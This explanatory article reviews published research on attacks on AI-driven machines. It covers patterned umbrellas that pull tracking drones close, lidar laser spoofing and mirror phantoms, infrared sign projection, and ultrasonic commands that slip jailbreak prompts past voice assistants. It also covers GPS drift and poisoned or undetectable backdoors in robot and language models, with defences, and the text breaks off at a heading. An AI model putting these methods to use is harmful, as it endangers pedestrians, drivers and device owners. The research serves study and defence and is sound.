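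The distance formula requires a ratio of heights, but Xie and colleagues use their shrink rate in it, which they define as a ratio of areas. If a box shrank to 30% of its area without changing shape, its height would fall only to 55% of the original, and the drone would settle at about 5.5 metres.

The pattern also has to keep working as the drone approaches and the umbrella fills more of the picture. The team therefore simulated progressively shorter distances when optimising it. This produced nested patterns, in which the model locks onto a smaller and smaller part as the camera gets closer.

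Researchers tested these patterns against tracking models they knew, but without flying the drone. Instead, an experimenter carried it forward until the tracking box returned to its original size. The nested patterns brought the drone within half a metre in every trial, while patterns optimised without the series of distances never did.

The team then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing which AI models they used. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, in six flights. It came within 6 metres in three flights and never within half a metre. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 are much lighter and normally follow at about 2 metres. The researchers counted an approach within half a metre as a crash, which happened in six flights with the Neo and eight with the HoverAir. These rates are rough, because six successes in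 ten flights are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 26% and 88%.

Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones. Its pattern was optimised without the series of distances and contains a shape like a standing person. In tests between known models, patterns of this kind also transferred better than nested ones, with average scores of 13.1% and 4.0% respectively. The patterns that pull a known drone closest may therefore be the least useful against an unknown one.

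A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the three drones in ten tests, so hiding behind an umbrella isn't enough. Another patterned umbrella with similar colours also failed. A printed photograph of a person would have been a useful comparison. In the digital tests, photographs scored 36.0% on average when the person and place were familiar, about the same as the 33.9% for patterns without the series of distances, so the commercial drones might also have followed an ordinary picture of a person.

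The attacker must also aim the umbrella at the drone. In simulation, the pattern still worked when the aim was off by about 10° but was much less effective at 30°. Xie and colleagues did not measure this in flight because the angle is hard to control.

To find out whether the umbrella looks suspicious, the researchers showed it to 200 people in the United States together with eight ordinary umbrellas. Ten people, or 5%, picked it as the most suspicious, although the main text of the paper gives 5.9%. The researchers asked only which umbrella was the most suspicious, so the result doesn't show how many people would have been wary of this one on its own. About 79% saw nothing abnormal in using an umbrella on a dry day, but they had watched a video of someone holding an umbrella in a crowd. In the flights, the attack worked better when the attacker crouched behind the umbrella and pointed it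 at the drone, which would probably attract more attention.

The drone's operator may have a better chance of noticing. DJI's remote controller draws the tracking box on its screen, and a recording of one attack shows the box shrinking to a small part of the umbrella. However, the drone was flying forward at 5 metres a second and descending at 2.5, fast enough to cover 10 metres in under two seconds. Xie and colleagues also point out that someone being stalked with a drone could use the umbrella in self-defence.

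### Defences against attackers who know them

A defence that stops existing patterns may fail once attackers include it in their optimisation, for example by adding a term to *L* for every alarm they want to avoid. Xie and colleagues did this with two consistency checks, which compare the tracking model's output with other evidence. PercepGuard examines the last ten boxes and raises an alarm if they don't change the way a pedestrian's would. VOGUES compares the tracked box with the results of a separate object detector and a model that estimates body posture. The average alarm rates were:

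| Check | Normal tracking | Harmless umbrella | Ordinary FlyTrap | FlyTrap adapted to the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

VOGUES still caught about half of the adapted attacks, but it raised even more alarms for harmless umbrellas. Adapting the patterns made the attacks only slightly less effective. Against the tracking model MixFormer, their average score fell from 78.7% to 76.8% when adapted to evade PercepGuard and to 69.4% when adapted to evade VOGUES.

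A third check, VisionGuard, looks for abrupt movements of the drone itself. In a simulator, it missed the attack at every setting tried, but this test used only one attack sequence of about 13 seconds.

Some defences for traffic signs look for suspicious areas in the picture and mask them. The DiffSign paper tested three of these defences. With NutNet, the attack succeeded 44% of the time, but the sign-recognition model detected only 4% of genuine signs. With NAPGuard, the model detected 97% of genuine signs, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time. With the third, SAC, the attack succeeded 58% of the time. The paper did not adapt the attack to any of these defences, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. Simple filters such as blurring or JPEG compression need little computing power, but even at high strength they stopped only some of the attacks.

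Even a 44% success rate is far too high for attacks that create false signs, because over 20 independent frames such an attack would produce a false sign at least once with a probability above 99.99%. Attacks that hide real signs are easier to defend against, because a car that stores past detections needs to detect the sign only once.

Requiring ten matching frames in a row would stop most weak patterns, since a pattern that works in 44% of frames has about a 0.03% chance of working in all ten. But DiffSign's false speed limit worked in 97.7% of frames on a sunny day, which gives it a 79% chance of matching in all ten. The rule would also delay the recognition of genuine signs by about half a second at 20 frames a second.

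In adversarial training, the developers repeatedly search for the pattern that causes the largest error and adjust the weights to reduce that error:

*min over W of E[ max over A of L( F( x ⊕ t(A) ), y* ) ]*

Here *W* stands for the model's weights and *y** for the correct answer. The finished model takes no longer to run, which suits a cheap chip, but training takes much longer and the model usually loses some accuracy on ordinary pictures. Patterns that the search didn't find may still fool the model, and an attacker with a copy of it can look for new ones.

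Certified patch defences offer a guarantee against patches below a certain size. One design for classifying pictures runs the model separately on many narrow vertical bands of the picture and takes a vote. If a picture has 224 overlapping bands, each 4 pixels wide and shifted by one pixel, a patch 20 pixels wide can touch at most 23 of them. Each affected band can move one vote from the correct answer to another. So if the correct answer leads by more than 46 votes, no patch of that width can change the result, even if the attacker knows the defence completely. But the device has to run the model 224 times per picture, or 4,480 times a second for video at 20 frames a second.

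The defence's size limit is a problem against the attacks described here. The umbrella covers most of the person, and it takes up more of the picture as the drone approaches. A DiffSign poster isn't placed over a genuine sign, so the vote has no correct sign to recover. Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training or certified defence for the tracking models that drones use, since most work on these defences concerns models that only classify images.

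Other defences could be too slow for small devices. At 20 frames a second, a tracking model has 50 milliseconds to process each frame. PercepGuard adds only a small network that reads box coordinates, while VOGUES needs two more vision models. Another defence, designed for trackers, cleans each frame through repeated gradient calculations. Each calculation takes roughly as long as three normal runs of the model, so ten per frame would take about as long as 30 runs. Xie and colleagues consider this approach impractical for drones, which are more likely to lose the person they are tracking if the model runs slowly.

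Neither team measured how fast the defences would run on the chip of a drone, car or doorbell. The DiffSign experiments ran on a data-centre GPU, and Xie and colleagues ran their digital tests on two powerful desktop GPUs.

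## False signals sent to sensors and microphones

Sensor spoofing makes a device's measurements wrong, whereas a printed pattern is a misleading object that a camera records accurately. A spoofed laser scanner may detect a wall on an empty road, a microphone may record a sentence nobody said aloud, and a satellite receiver may calculate the wrong position. The machine-learning model may then work as intended on false data, and some of these attacks would succeed even against a device that has no such model.

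### How laser pulses add and remove objects

Many self-driving cars carry a lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser light, usually infrared. It sends out a pulse, times the reflection and calculates the distance

*d = ct/2*

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time until the reflection arrives. The formula divides by two because the light travels there and back. Light covers about 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds, so a false reflection that arrives 100 nanoseconds later than the real one moves the point 15 metres further away. The lidar repeats this in many directions and combines the results into a point cloud, which software then searches for cars and people.

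To make a lidar detect an object that isn't there, an attacker fires pulses at it that are stronger than the real reflections and timed as if they had bounced off, say, a wall. The lidar assigns each pulse to the direction it is scanning at that moment, so the attacker must know its scan pattern precisely. This works on older lidars with a fixed pattern, but many recent ones vary their timing at random, which makes it practically impossible to synchronise the pulses.

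An attacker can remove an object with a cruder method, firing pulses so rapidly that almost every measurement contains a false return and the points that belonged to a pedestrian scatter to random distances. This form of jamming requires no knowledge of the scan pattern.

Some lidars also use pulse fingerprinting. They appear to send pulses in pairs with a randomly varying gap and to accept only reflections with the matching gap, as Sato, Suzuki and colleagues infer in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), since manufacturers don't publish the details. If the lidar tolerates a timing error of *Tα* and the attacker's pulses are *Tᴀ* apart, the chance of an accidental match is

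*min(1, Tα/Tᴀ)*

If the interval between false pulses were ten times as long as the tolerance, the lidar would accept a false pulse in one measurement out of ten. Firing faster raises that rate but overheats the laser, which weakens its pulses until the real reflections are stronger. The team therefore fired only while the lidar was scanning the person or car they wanted to hide, and let the laser cool during the rest of the scan.

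### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

For the main experiment, the team rented a straight, flat private road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian who stood two metres from the lane. The attack device stood ten metres from the pedestrian, also two metres from the lane, and began firing when the car was about 110 metres away. An infrared camera located the lidar by the laser light it emitted, and a motor kept the attack lasers pointed at it. The car made four runs at each of six speeds between 10 and 60 km/h.

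The researchers used the simpler rapid-fire attack against a Livox Horizon, which isn't among the three fingerprinting models they identified. Against a Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting, they used the version with cooling pauses. A learned detection model searched each point cloud for the pedestrian. The results at 60 km/h, next to the detection rates without an attack, were:

| Distance from car to pedestrian | Horizon: detected without attack | Horizon: attack success | AT128: detected without attack | AT128: attack success |
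|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage. With the Horizon, the pedestrian therefore stayed hidden in nearly all frames until it was too late to stop.

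The AT128 results are less clear. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detection model missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so a 50% success rate there shows no obvious effect. The attack made a large difference only further away. The team mainly blames its optical receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's light, so the attack device didn't fire. In a stationary test from two metres away, the same attack removed all the AT128's points in the target area, while the simpler attack removed about 20% at most.

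In a separate test, Sato and colleagues attacked a small self-driving vehicle that ran Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system, and used an older lidar with a fixed scan pattern. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres before an inflatable car. Under attack, it drove into the inflatable car at up to 5 km/h. In another run, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a fake wall that the attack had added to the lidar's point cloud. The software found obstacles by grouping neighbouring points, a conventional method that uses no trained model, so the error that caused the collision came only from the lidar.

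The tests therefore did not include an attack on a self-driving car at 60 km/h. The fast runs show that the attack can hide a person from the detection model, and the slow runs show that missing points can lead to a crash.

### Aiming, cost and range

Researchers disagree about how practical such attacks are. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes spoofing as hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it requires precise aiming, tight timing and continuous contact with the sensor. Stressing these difficulties supports the paper's proposed alternative, malware inside the lidar. *ATLAS* (2026), a simulated benchmark of lidar attacks, treats roadside attacks as practical because the attacker needs only publicly available scan patterns and no access to the detection model. Random timing on newer lidars makes those patterns much less useful, at least for attacks that create fake objects.

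The driving tests partly resolve the doubt about aiming. At 100 metres, an error of one degree moves the beam about 1.7 metres off target. The motor could turn in steps of 0.088 degrees, or about 15 centimetres at that distance, and each of the two beams was about 60 centimetres wide. Success didn't clearly fall as the car went faster. Between 20 and 30 metres, two beams removed 97% of the pedestrian's lidar points, while a single beam with the same lens size removed only 63%. But the device aimed only sideways, and the team set it to the lidar's known height in advance. A hill or an unfamiliar vehicle would also require vertical aiming.

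The device contained about $2,300 worth of parts. In their conference slides, Sato and colleagues add about $10,000 for laboratory instruments and say the engineering effort is a further obstacle. Most of the instrument cost was for a signal generator, which they believe a board costing a few hundred dollars could replace. An organised group could afford these costs, though they are high for a prank.

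The team informed five lidar suppliers and eight companies that develop self-driving cars. One carmaker asked them to delay publication while it investigated the impact. Commercial robotaxis may have countermeasures that these experiments didn't test.

### Mirrors, electromagnetic interference and infrared light

A mirror can deceive a lidar without any electronics. It redirects the lidar's pulse onto another surface, and the light returns by the same route. The lidar assumes a straight path, so it places that surface behind the mirror, at the distance

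*d = d₁ + d₂*

where *d₁* is the distance from the lidar to the mirror and *d₂* the distance from the mirror to the surface. If the mirror is 5 metres from the car and a wall is 4 metres from the mirror, a phantom wall appears 9 metres away.

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, placed about $60 worth of mirror tiles at the edge of an intersection to create a phantom obstacle. With six tiles, a learned detection model labelled the phantom as a car with 74% confidence, and a Kia Soul driving itself at 8 km/h stopped for it. With the mirrors at 30 degrees, the phantom appeared only when the car was a few metres away and caused an emergency stop. At 60 degrees, the car stopped less abruptly, before it reached the turn. The car's own software didn't cause a collision in these tests, but in a simulation, a second vehicle hit the braking car from behind.

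They also placed a mirror in front of a traffic cone, which made the cone vanish from the point cloud of a parked car four metres away. The mirror is then in the car's path, where a driver would see it, which limits the attack's usefulness.

Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report in *PhantomLiDAR* that electromagnetic interference can affect a lidar's receiving circuit, internal monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts. In tests on five commercial lidars, they disturbed, added and removed points, and could switch a lidar off. They also tried the attack in moving scenarios. A car should easily detect that its lidar has switched off, but a few added points are harder to recognise as false.

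Attackers can target cameras with near-infrared light, which people can't see but many cameras record. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, printed patterns on transparent film and projected them onto traffic signs with an infrared lamp. A camera in a car driving past at 30 km/h recorded the signs, and research models misread a higher speed limit as a lower one in 98.0% of frames. Another pattern hid signs in 85.7% of frames. A car that remembers signs, like three of the four that Wang and colleagues tested, might still detect them in the remaining frames.

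The infrared spot alone did not change the model's answer, so the attack needs both a camera that records infrared light and a model that misreads the pattern. It also works poorly in bright light. In digital tests on German speed limit signs, the success rate fell from about 92% at 2,000 lux to 41% at 4,000 lux. A sunny day is far brighter than that, and the outdoor tests took place at only about 1,000 lux.

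These attacks differ considerably in what they require and what people nearby could notice:

| Attack | Equipment | Conditions tested | Visible to a bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser pulses | Lasers, infrared camera and motor, about $2,300 plus instruments | Up to 110 m, car at up to 60 km/h | A device beside the road, but no beam |
| Mirrors | Mirror tiles, about $60 | Hidden cone at 4 m, phantom car at 8 km/h | The mirrors, unless disguised |
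| Electromagnetic interference | A source of interference | Five commercial lidars, including trials in motion | No light, at most the source |
| Infrared projection | Lamp and film, under $50 | Lamp 2 m from the sign, car at up to 30 km/h | A normal sign and perhaps a small box |

Zimmer and colleagues argue that an attacker could hide their box behind a bush. They tested two camera modules that lack infrared filters, but did not test a production car. They cite evidence that many modern cars, including the Tesla Model 3, also lack these filters. They reported their findings to Tesla, Mercedes, Mobileye and two sensor makers.

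### Commands that people can't hear

Inaudible voice commands exploit a flaw in the microphone's amplifier. A perfect amplifier would output an enlarged copy of the signal *s*. A real one also adds a small amount of the signal squared:

*output = a₁s + a₂s²*

The attacker takes a recorded command *v* and uses it to vary the loudness of an ultrasonic tone with frequency *f*:

*s = (1 + v) cos(2πft)*

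People hear nothing, since all of this signal lies above the range of human hearing. Squaring it in the amplifier gives

*a₂s² = (a₂/2)(1 + 2v + v²)(1 + cos(4πft))*

The cosine term lies at around twice the ultrasonic frequency, and the device filters it out. This leaves *(a₂/2)(1 + 2v + v²)*, which *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) also derives. This expression contains the command *v* at normal speech frequencies, plus some distortion from *v²*. For example, a 30 kHz tone whose loudness varies 1,000 times a second consists of tones at 29, 30 and 31 kHz. The amplifier produces their differences, 1 and 2 kHz, which a person could easily hear if they existed outside the microphone.

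The speech recognition model then receives something close to an ordinary recording and transcribes it correctly. The fault lies in the microphone, so a voice-controlled device with hand-written rules would have the same problem. Attacks that hide commands in music instead exploit the learned component. *MetaGuardian* (2025) describes one such attack, CommanderSong, which makes small changes to a song that a speech model interprets as a command.

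The early ultrasonic attacks, DolphinAttack (2017) and SurfingAttack (2020), used special hardware. NUIT (2023) made the method easier by playing the commands through ordinary loudspeakers. Distance and obstacles remained a problem. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addressed both by sending ultrasonic commands to voice assistants through solid materials. Sound waves of different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which garbles speech, so *SUAD* adjusts the command to the material and distance.

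Assistants built on language models give attackers another target. A jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model ignore its safety rules, is often much longer than a command to open a door. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) argues that older ultrasonic methods can't reproduce such long prompts reliably because the result varies too much between devices and rooms. It presents a near-ultrasonic signal that an ordinary device's microphone turns back into an accurate copy of the prompt. Attackers can also use an audio language model's weights to calculate misleading speech, but the result is audible, and companies usually let outsiders use these models only through a programming interface, which doesn't expose the weights.

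In this attack, the microphone picks up a prompt that people cannot hear and passes it to the model, which acts on it. Better microphones would stop only this inaudible version, because an attacker could still play the same prompt aloud in an empty room. If someone is at home, they may notice either version afterwards, since many assistants confirm a command with a light or a spoken reply.

### Satellite positions that drift

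A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of very weak radio signals. Civilian GPS signals have no authentication, according to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026), so a receiver can lock on to an attacker's stronger signal and accept its false timing.

Jamming drowns positioning signals in noise. The drone's receiver loses its position, and the drone can warn its operator, hover or land. Spoofing replaces the real signals with false ones, so the receiver keeps reporting a position with no sign of a fault. A sudden jump of 100 metres would still look suspicious, because the drone's motion sensors would have registered no such movement. Attackers therefore shift the position gradually.

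To see why this works, suppose a simplified drone rejects any satellite position more than 5 metres from its own estimate and moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards each position it accepts. A false position that always stays 4 metres ahead of the estimate passes the check and moves the estimate 0.8 metres with each reading. At ten readings a second, a hovering drone's estimate would move 8 metres every second. The drone would then fly in the opposite direction to correct a movement that never happened, as the University of Texas drone did when it descended.

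Real flight software uses a more sophisticated filter but has a similar weakness. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) tested the flight controller PX4, which compares each satellite reading with its prediction and expresses the gap as a test ratio. A value above 1 means the gap is too large. The ratio stayed below 1 even though the attack moved the estimated latitude by 0.0003 degrees every three seconds, or about 11 metres a second.

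These attacks don't require the drone to have a learned component, but a learned component that plans its route will use the false position. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) examines a drone controlled by a learned policy, a model that chooses movements from what the drone senses. The attack adds a constant offset to the position and requires no knowledge of the model. The paper treats such large errors as a different problem from the small, calculated changes used in adversarial training, so a policy trained against those changes isn't necessarily prepared for a false position.

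According to the drone swarm paper, most defences for single drones ignore position errors of up to 10 metres because they look the same as ordinary GPS errors. A lone drone over a field can usually tolerate an error of that size. In a swarm, however, each drone adjusts to the positions of its neighbours, so one false position can lead to collisions between other drones.

Satellite spoofing, unlike the lidar attacks, already happens outside research. Taylor (2025) reports in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* that attacks on aircraft have surged recently and that receivers often accept the false signals as valid.

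### Filters and redesigned sensors

Random pulse timing stops attackers from creating a precise false object, but it doesn't stop attacks that use a mirror, because a mirror returns the lidar's own light. *MirrorDrift* (2026) demonstrated this with an AT128, the fingerprinting lidar from the driving tests. A moving mirror caused position errors of up to 6.03 metres in software that locates a vehicle by matching successive lidar scans. The attack needed no laser or special hardware.

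Stronger fingerprints would make accidental matches less likely, but they require more pulses. Sato and colleagues warn that firing twice as many pulses in the same time doubles the laser power, which could endanger people's eyes. Weaker pulses would avoid this but reduce the lidar's range. Fingerprinting also works better in some products than in others, and the simple rapid-fire attack defeated the version in the Livox Mid-360. Manufacturers introduced both features to prevent interference between lidars, and security was only a side benefit.

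Rapid-fire attacks leave a distinctive random pattern, so software should be able to recognise that something is wrong, and the car can then at least slow down. Recovering the hidden pedestrian is much harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that the false points look statistically like real ones and the point cloud retains almost no information about the scene. Its proposed defence tries to rebuild the scene from the full light signal that the sensor received. Most lidars would need a different interface or a redesign to provide this signal to the car.

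An infrared filter on a camera blocks the invisible patterns, but it also reduces the light available at night and can make lane markings harder to detect, so some carmakers leave it out. Zimmer and colleagues developed a software check that counts the separate shapes on a sign, because their attack patterns add many. It reduced the attack's success rate to about 2% for stationary cameras but only to 25.3% from a moving car, where it also rejected about 3% of genuine signs. The check relies on a large image model, which could be too slow for a car's chip, and an attacker who knows about the check could try patterns with fewer shapes.

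A filter could remove ultrasound before it reaches a microphone's amplifier, but not afterwards, because the squaring in the amplifier shifts the hidden command to normal speech frequencies. *MetaGuardian* notes practical difficulties with altering commercial microphones or attaching external filters, and instead proposes acoustic metamaterials, which are structures whose shape determines which sounds pass through. Liu and colleagues suggest playing a second ultrasonic signal that garbles the hidden command but leaves normal speech intact. Their signal is designed to block inaudible commands, so it probably wouldn't stop commands hidden in audible music.

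### Comparing several sensors

A car with a camera and a lidar can check one against the other, but it needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from the lidar in 96% of frames, and the camera misses people in 10% of frames for ordinary reasons. If the car brakes when either sensor detects someone, and the errors are independent, it misses the pedestrian in

*0.96 × 0.10 ≈ 10%*

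of frames. If it brakes only when both agree, it detects the pedestrian in just 0.04 × 0.90, or about 4%. The first rule protects well against hidden objects, but a phantom in either sensor will stop the car. The second prevents most phantom braking at the cost of making real people easier to hide.

Carmakers can't treat every disagreement between sensors as an attack, because a camera often misses an obstacle in the dark that the lidar detects clearly. Yahia and colleagues point out that a mirror phantom looks like this kind of ordinary mismatch, so a cautious car may brake for it.

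They also tried a thermal camera, which showed the mirror as a cool rectangle on warm asphalt and no heat where the phantom car was supposed to be. But the contrast can disappear in hot weather, and a real car that has been parked for hours may be no warmer than the road. It is therefore risky for a vehicle to keep driving only because an obstacle has no visible heat signature.

Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) showed in *D-SLAMSpoof* that false lidar points can mislead a vehicle about its position even in cities and indoors, where many landmarks normally help it. Their defence compares the position estimated from lidar with one calculated from motion sensors, which laser light doesn't affect. They report that it detects the attack accurately and limits drift in the estimated position.

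Calculating position from accelerometer readings works best over short periods. If an accelerometer has a constant error *b*, the calculated position is wrong by *½bt²* after *t* seconds. An error of 0.01 m/s² puts the position off by half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The system has to tolerate this growing uncertainty or correct it with other sensors, and an attacker who shifts the position slowly enough may stay within the tolerance.

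Adding a second lidar may not help much. Lidars interfere with each other when they scan the same area, and car designers tend to give each one its own area, so an attacker has to deceive only the one that covers the pedestrian. The attacker could also set up a second device. Adding other types of sensor makes an attack harder, but researchers have published attacks on cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors too.

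A single object can also deceive the models that interpret camera and lidar data at the same time. *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*, a 2021 paper by Cao, Wang and colleagues, describes such attacks on cars that combine the two sensors. An object's shape affects both the camera image and the lidar's point cloud, so an attacker can search for a shape that both models fail to recognise. Because both sensors still measure the object correctly, comparing them raises no alarm. The attack exploits the learned components, so a better lidar or camera wouldn't necessarily stop it.

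## Hidden triggers built into a model

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker builds into a model, unlike an adversarial pattern, which exploits a weakness the model already has. The trigger for a backdoor can be an ordinary object, such as an upside-down cup.

### How a backdoor gets in

Some newer robots run a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Developers usually download a general model and fine-tune it, training it further on recordings of people steering the robot through its tasks. Anyone who supplies or handles those recordings can add altered ones. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) poisoned a tenth of the recordings and assumed that the attacker knows nothing about the model the victim will train.

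A smaller share of poisoned recordings can be enough. In *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), attacks on one simulated robot model succeeded 61% of the time on average with 2% of the recordings poisoned, and 75% with 4%. In a data set the size of openpilot's 2.5 million minutes of driving video, 2% would be about 35 days of footage, which is a lot for one customer to upload. But the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes, although the larger models had learned from far more text. This may not hold for driving models.

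An attacker can also download an open robot model, add a backdoor and publish the result as an improved version, as assumed in *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Any developer who builds on that version may inherit the backdoor.

Companies that keep their model weights secret often let customers upload training examples to fine-tune a model and then use it. Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *BEAT*, treat this as another way to plant a backdoor, and their experiments included OpenAI's GPT-4o. The provider can inspect the uploaded examples, whereas nobody supervises what people do with downloaded weights. If a developer sends their own data to an outside fine-tuning service, the service itself could add a backdoor.

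The last opportunity comes when a developer converts the finished model to a smaller format, because the conversion itself can activate a backdoor.

### What the attacker trains for

The attacker wants normal answers on ordinary inputs and a chosen answer on triggered ones. In symbols, the training looks for weights *W* that achieve

*min over W of E[ L( F(x), y ) ] + λ · E[ L( F(x ⊕ t), y′ ) ]*

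Here *x* is an ordinary input with the correct answer *y*, *x ⊕ t* is that input with the trigger added, and *y′* is the answer the attacker wants. *L* again measures the gap between the model's output and the desired one, and *λ* sets how much weight the backdoor gets.

An and colleagues tested each part by leaving it out. Without the first part, the robot failed every task, whether or not the trigger was present. Without the second, the trigger had no effect. With both, one model completed 97.8% of its ordinary tasks in a simulated test suite, and failed all of them when a cup in the scene stood upside down. An upright cup caused failures in only about 10% of cases. The team also added a third term that keeps the arm's speed close to normal. Without it, the speed jumped erratically, so a simple speed limit might have caught the attack.

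The choice of *y′* also matters. Guo and colleagues found that random false movements gave the model no consistent pattern to learn, so they reversed each recorded movement instead, making the arm move away from an object it should reach for. In one task this raised the attack's success rate from 75.6% to 91.4%, and the robot also did its normal work better.

A model with a backdoor may not learn to tell inputs that contain the trigger from inputs that don't. Zhan and colleagues used household objects as triggers, and an object looks different from every angle. After ordinary training on a mix of both kinds of input, the backdoor activated on up to 80% of inputs without the trigger. They then trained the model on pairs of pictures of the same scene, one with the object and one without, and rewarded it for acting differently. In simulated homes, a robot told to clean the room could then respond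 to the sight of a knife by picking it up and putting it on the sofa. Such attacks succeeded in up to 80% of trials.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

Suppose a trigger occurs by chance in a share *p* of inputs. The probability that *N* independent tests include it at least once is

*1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

If the chance *p* that a test contains the trigger is one in a million, 100,000 tests have about a 9.5% chance of including it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3 million tests. If each test lasts 30 seconds, like the task recordings that Guo and colleagues used, those tests would take one robot nearly three years. The tester must also recognise that the failure isn't an ordinary mistake.

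Real tests are less independent than the formula assumes. A laboratory that always starts its robot arm from the same position will never trigger a backdoor that requires a different starting position, however often it repeats the test.

The formula also shows that the attacker faces a trade-off between common and rare triggers. Upside-down cups are common on draining boards, so owners of a robot with that trigger would soon see it fail, though they might blame its clumsiness. A rare trigger avoids this, but the attacker then has to make it occur. It could still occur somewhere by chance. If a million robots each handle one input a day and *p* is one in a million, about one robot will encounter the trigger each day, usually in a different home.

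Performance on normal tasks is a poor indicator of a backdoor. When Guo and colleagues tested the robot model π0 on a block-moving task, the clean version succeeded 100% of the time and the backdoored one 96.3%. A developer who never had the clean version would have nothing to compare the lower figure with. The model that An and colleagues backdoored with the cup even did slightly better than the clean one, at 97.8% against 95.8%.

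### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that better tests can't solve the problem completely. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. For every such test *D*,

*| P(D flags F′) − P(D flags F) | ≤ ε(n)*

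where *F* is the honest model and *F′* the backdoored one. The number *n* sets the strength of the cryptography, much like the length of a key, and *ε* shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*.

One of their constructions uses digital signatures. Someone with a private key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody without the private key can forge one in a realistic time. The attacker builds such a check into the model. If certain fine details of an input form a valid signature of the rest, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it gives its normal one. The attacker can turn any input into a trigger by changing it slightly. A tester who only submits inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference. At a common security level, *p* in the testing formula would be about 2⁻¹²⁸, so even a trillion tests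 would almost certainly find nothing. A recorded trigger doesn't help either, because its signature fits only that input.

This works with any model, but someone who opens the file might find the signature check. Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training method and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof that the backdoor stays hidden assumes that a problem from lattice cryptography, continuous learning with errors, is hard to solve. It covers a simple type of model called random Fourier features, and there is a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer of random weights. The proof doesn't extend to the much more complicated deep networks in cars and cameras.

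The result therefore rules out a scanner that is certain to find every backdoor, but the backdoors attackers would use in practice may still be detectable. The signature construction needs exact control over the digital input. A camera filming a signed picture would probably blur the details and destroy the signature, so the construction suits uploaded files better than objects in front of a lens.

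A buyer can prevent the second attack by supplying the random numbers used in training and verifying the training. In 2024, Goldwasser and other colleagues also showed that, for some mathematically simple tasks, a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it.

### Backdoors in robot arms

Guo and colleagues wanted a trigger that doesn't depend on the light or the camera angle, so they used the position of the robot arm's six joints at the start of a task. A search program tested small changes to the normal starting position on a substitute model and kept those that had a strong effect with only a small shift. The search took about two hours per task. To use the backdoor, someone must put the arm in the trigger position. The researchers suggest that a maintenance technician who calibrates the robot could do this, which is more plausible in a factory than in a home.

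They tested five models on the SO-101, a cheap 3D-printed arm, with tasks such as opening a drawer. With the trigger, the arm failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials, averaging above 90% for every model. These figures include failures that would have happened anyway, but for most combinations that makes little difference. When a backdoored model called ACT controlled the arm, it failed to put a block in a bin in 21.4% of trials without the trigger and 98.3% with it.

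Two earlier attacks that use visible objects as triggers succeeded in only 36% to 76% of the physical trials. In a simulator, all three attacks reached 80% to 90% in most tests, so the simulation did not show the advantage of using the starting position as a trigger. On the longest simulated tasks, two models with the starting-position backdoor failed in 45.7% and 43.2% of trials with the trigger, but in 51.7% and 53.9% without it. Their failures with the trigger therefore cannot be counted as evidence that the attack worked.

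Li and colleagues compared simulated and physical attacks on the same type of model, using a Franka laboratory arm. An existing attack, TabVLA, makes the gripper open when the trigger appears. It succeeded in about 94% of simulated trials and 20% of physical ones. Their own attack, BackdoorVLA, has a harder goal. When a blue cube is in view and the instruction contains a certain phrase, the arm carries out a whole sequence of actions chosen by the attacker, such as putting a piece of fried chicken on a plate instead of in the bin. This worked in 48% of simulated trials and 50% of physical ones. However, the simulated and physical tasks were different, and the backdoored arm completed only 60% of its ordinary physical tasks, so the similar success rates may be partly a coincidence.

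### Triggers that need a code word or a rough floor

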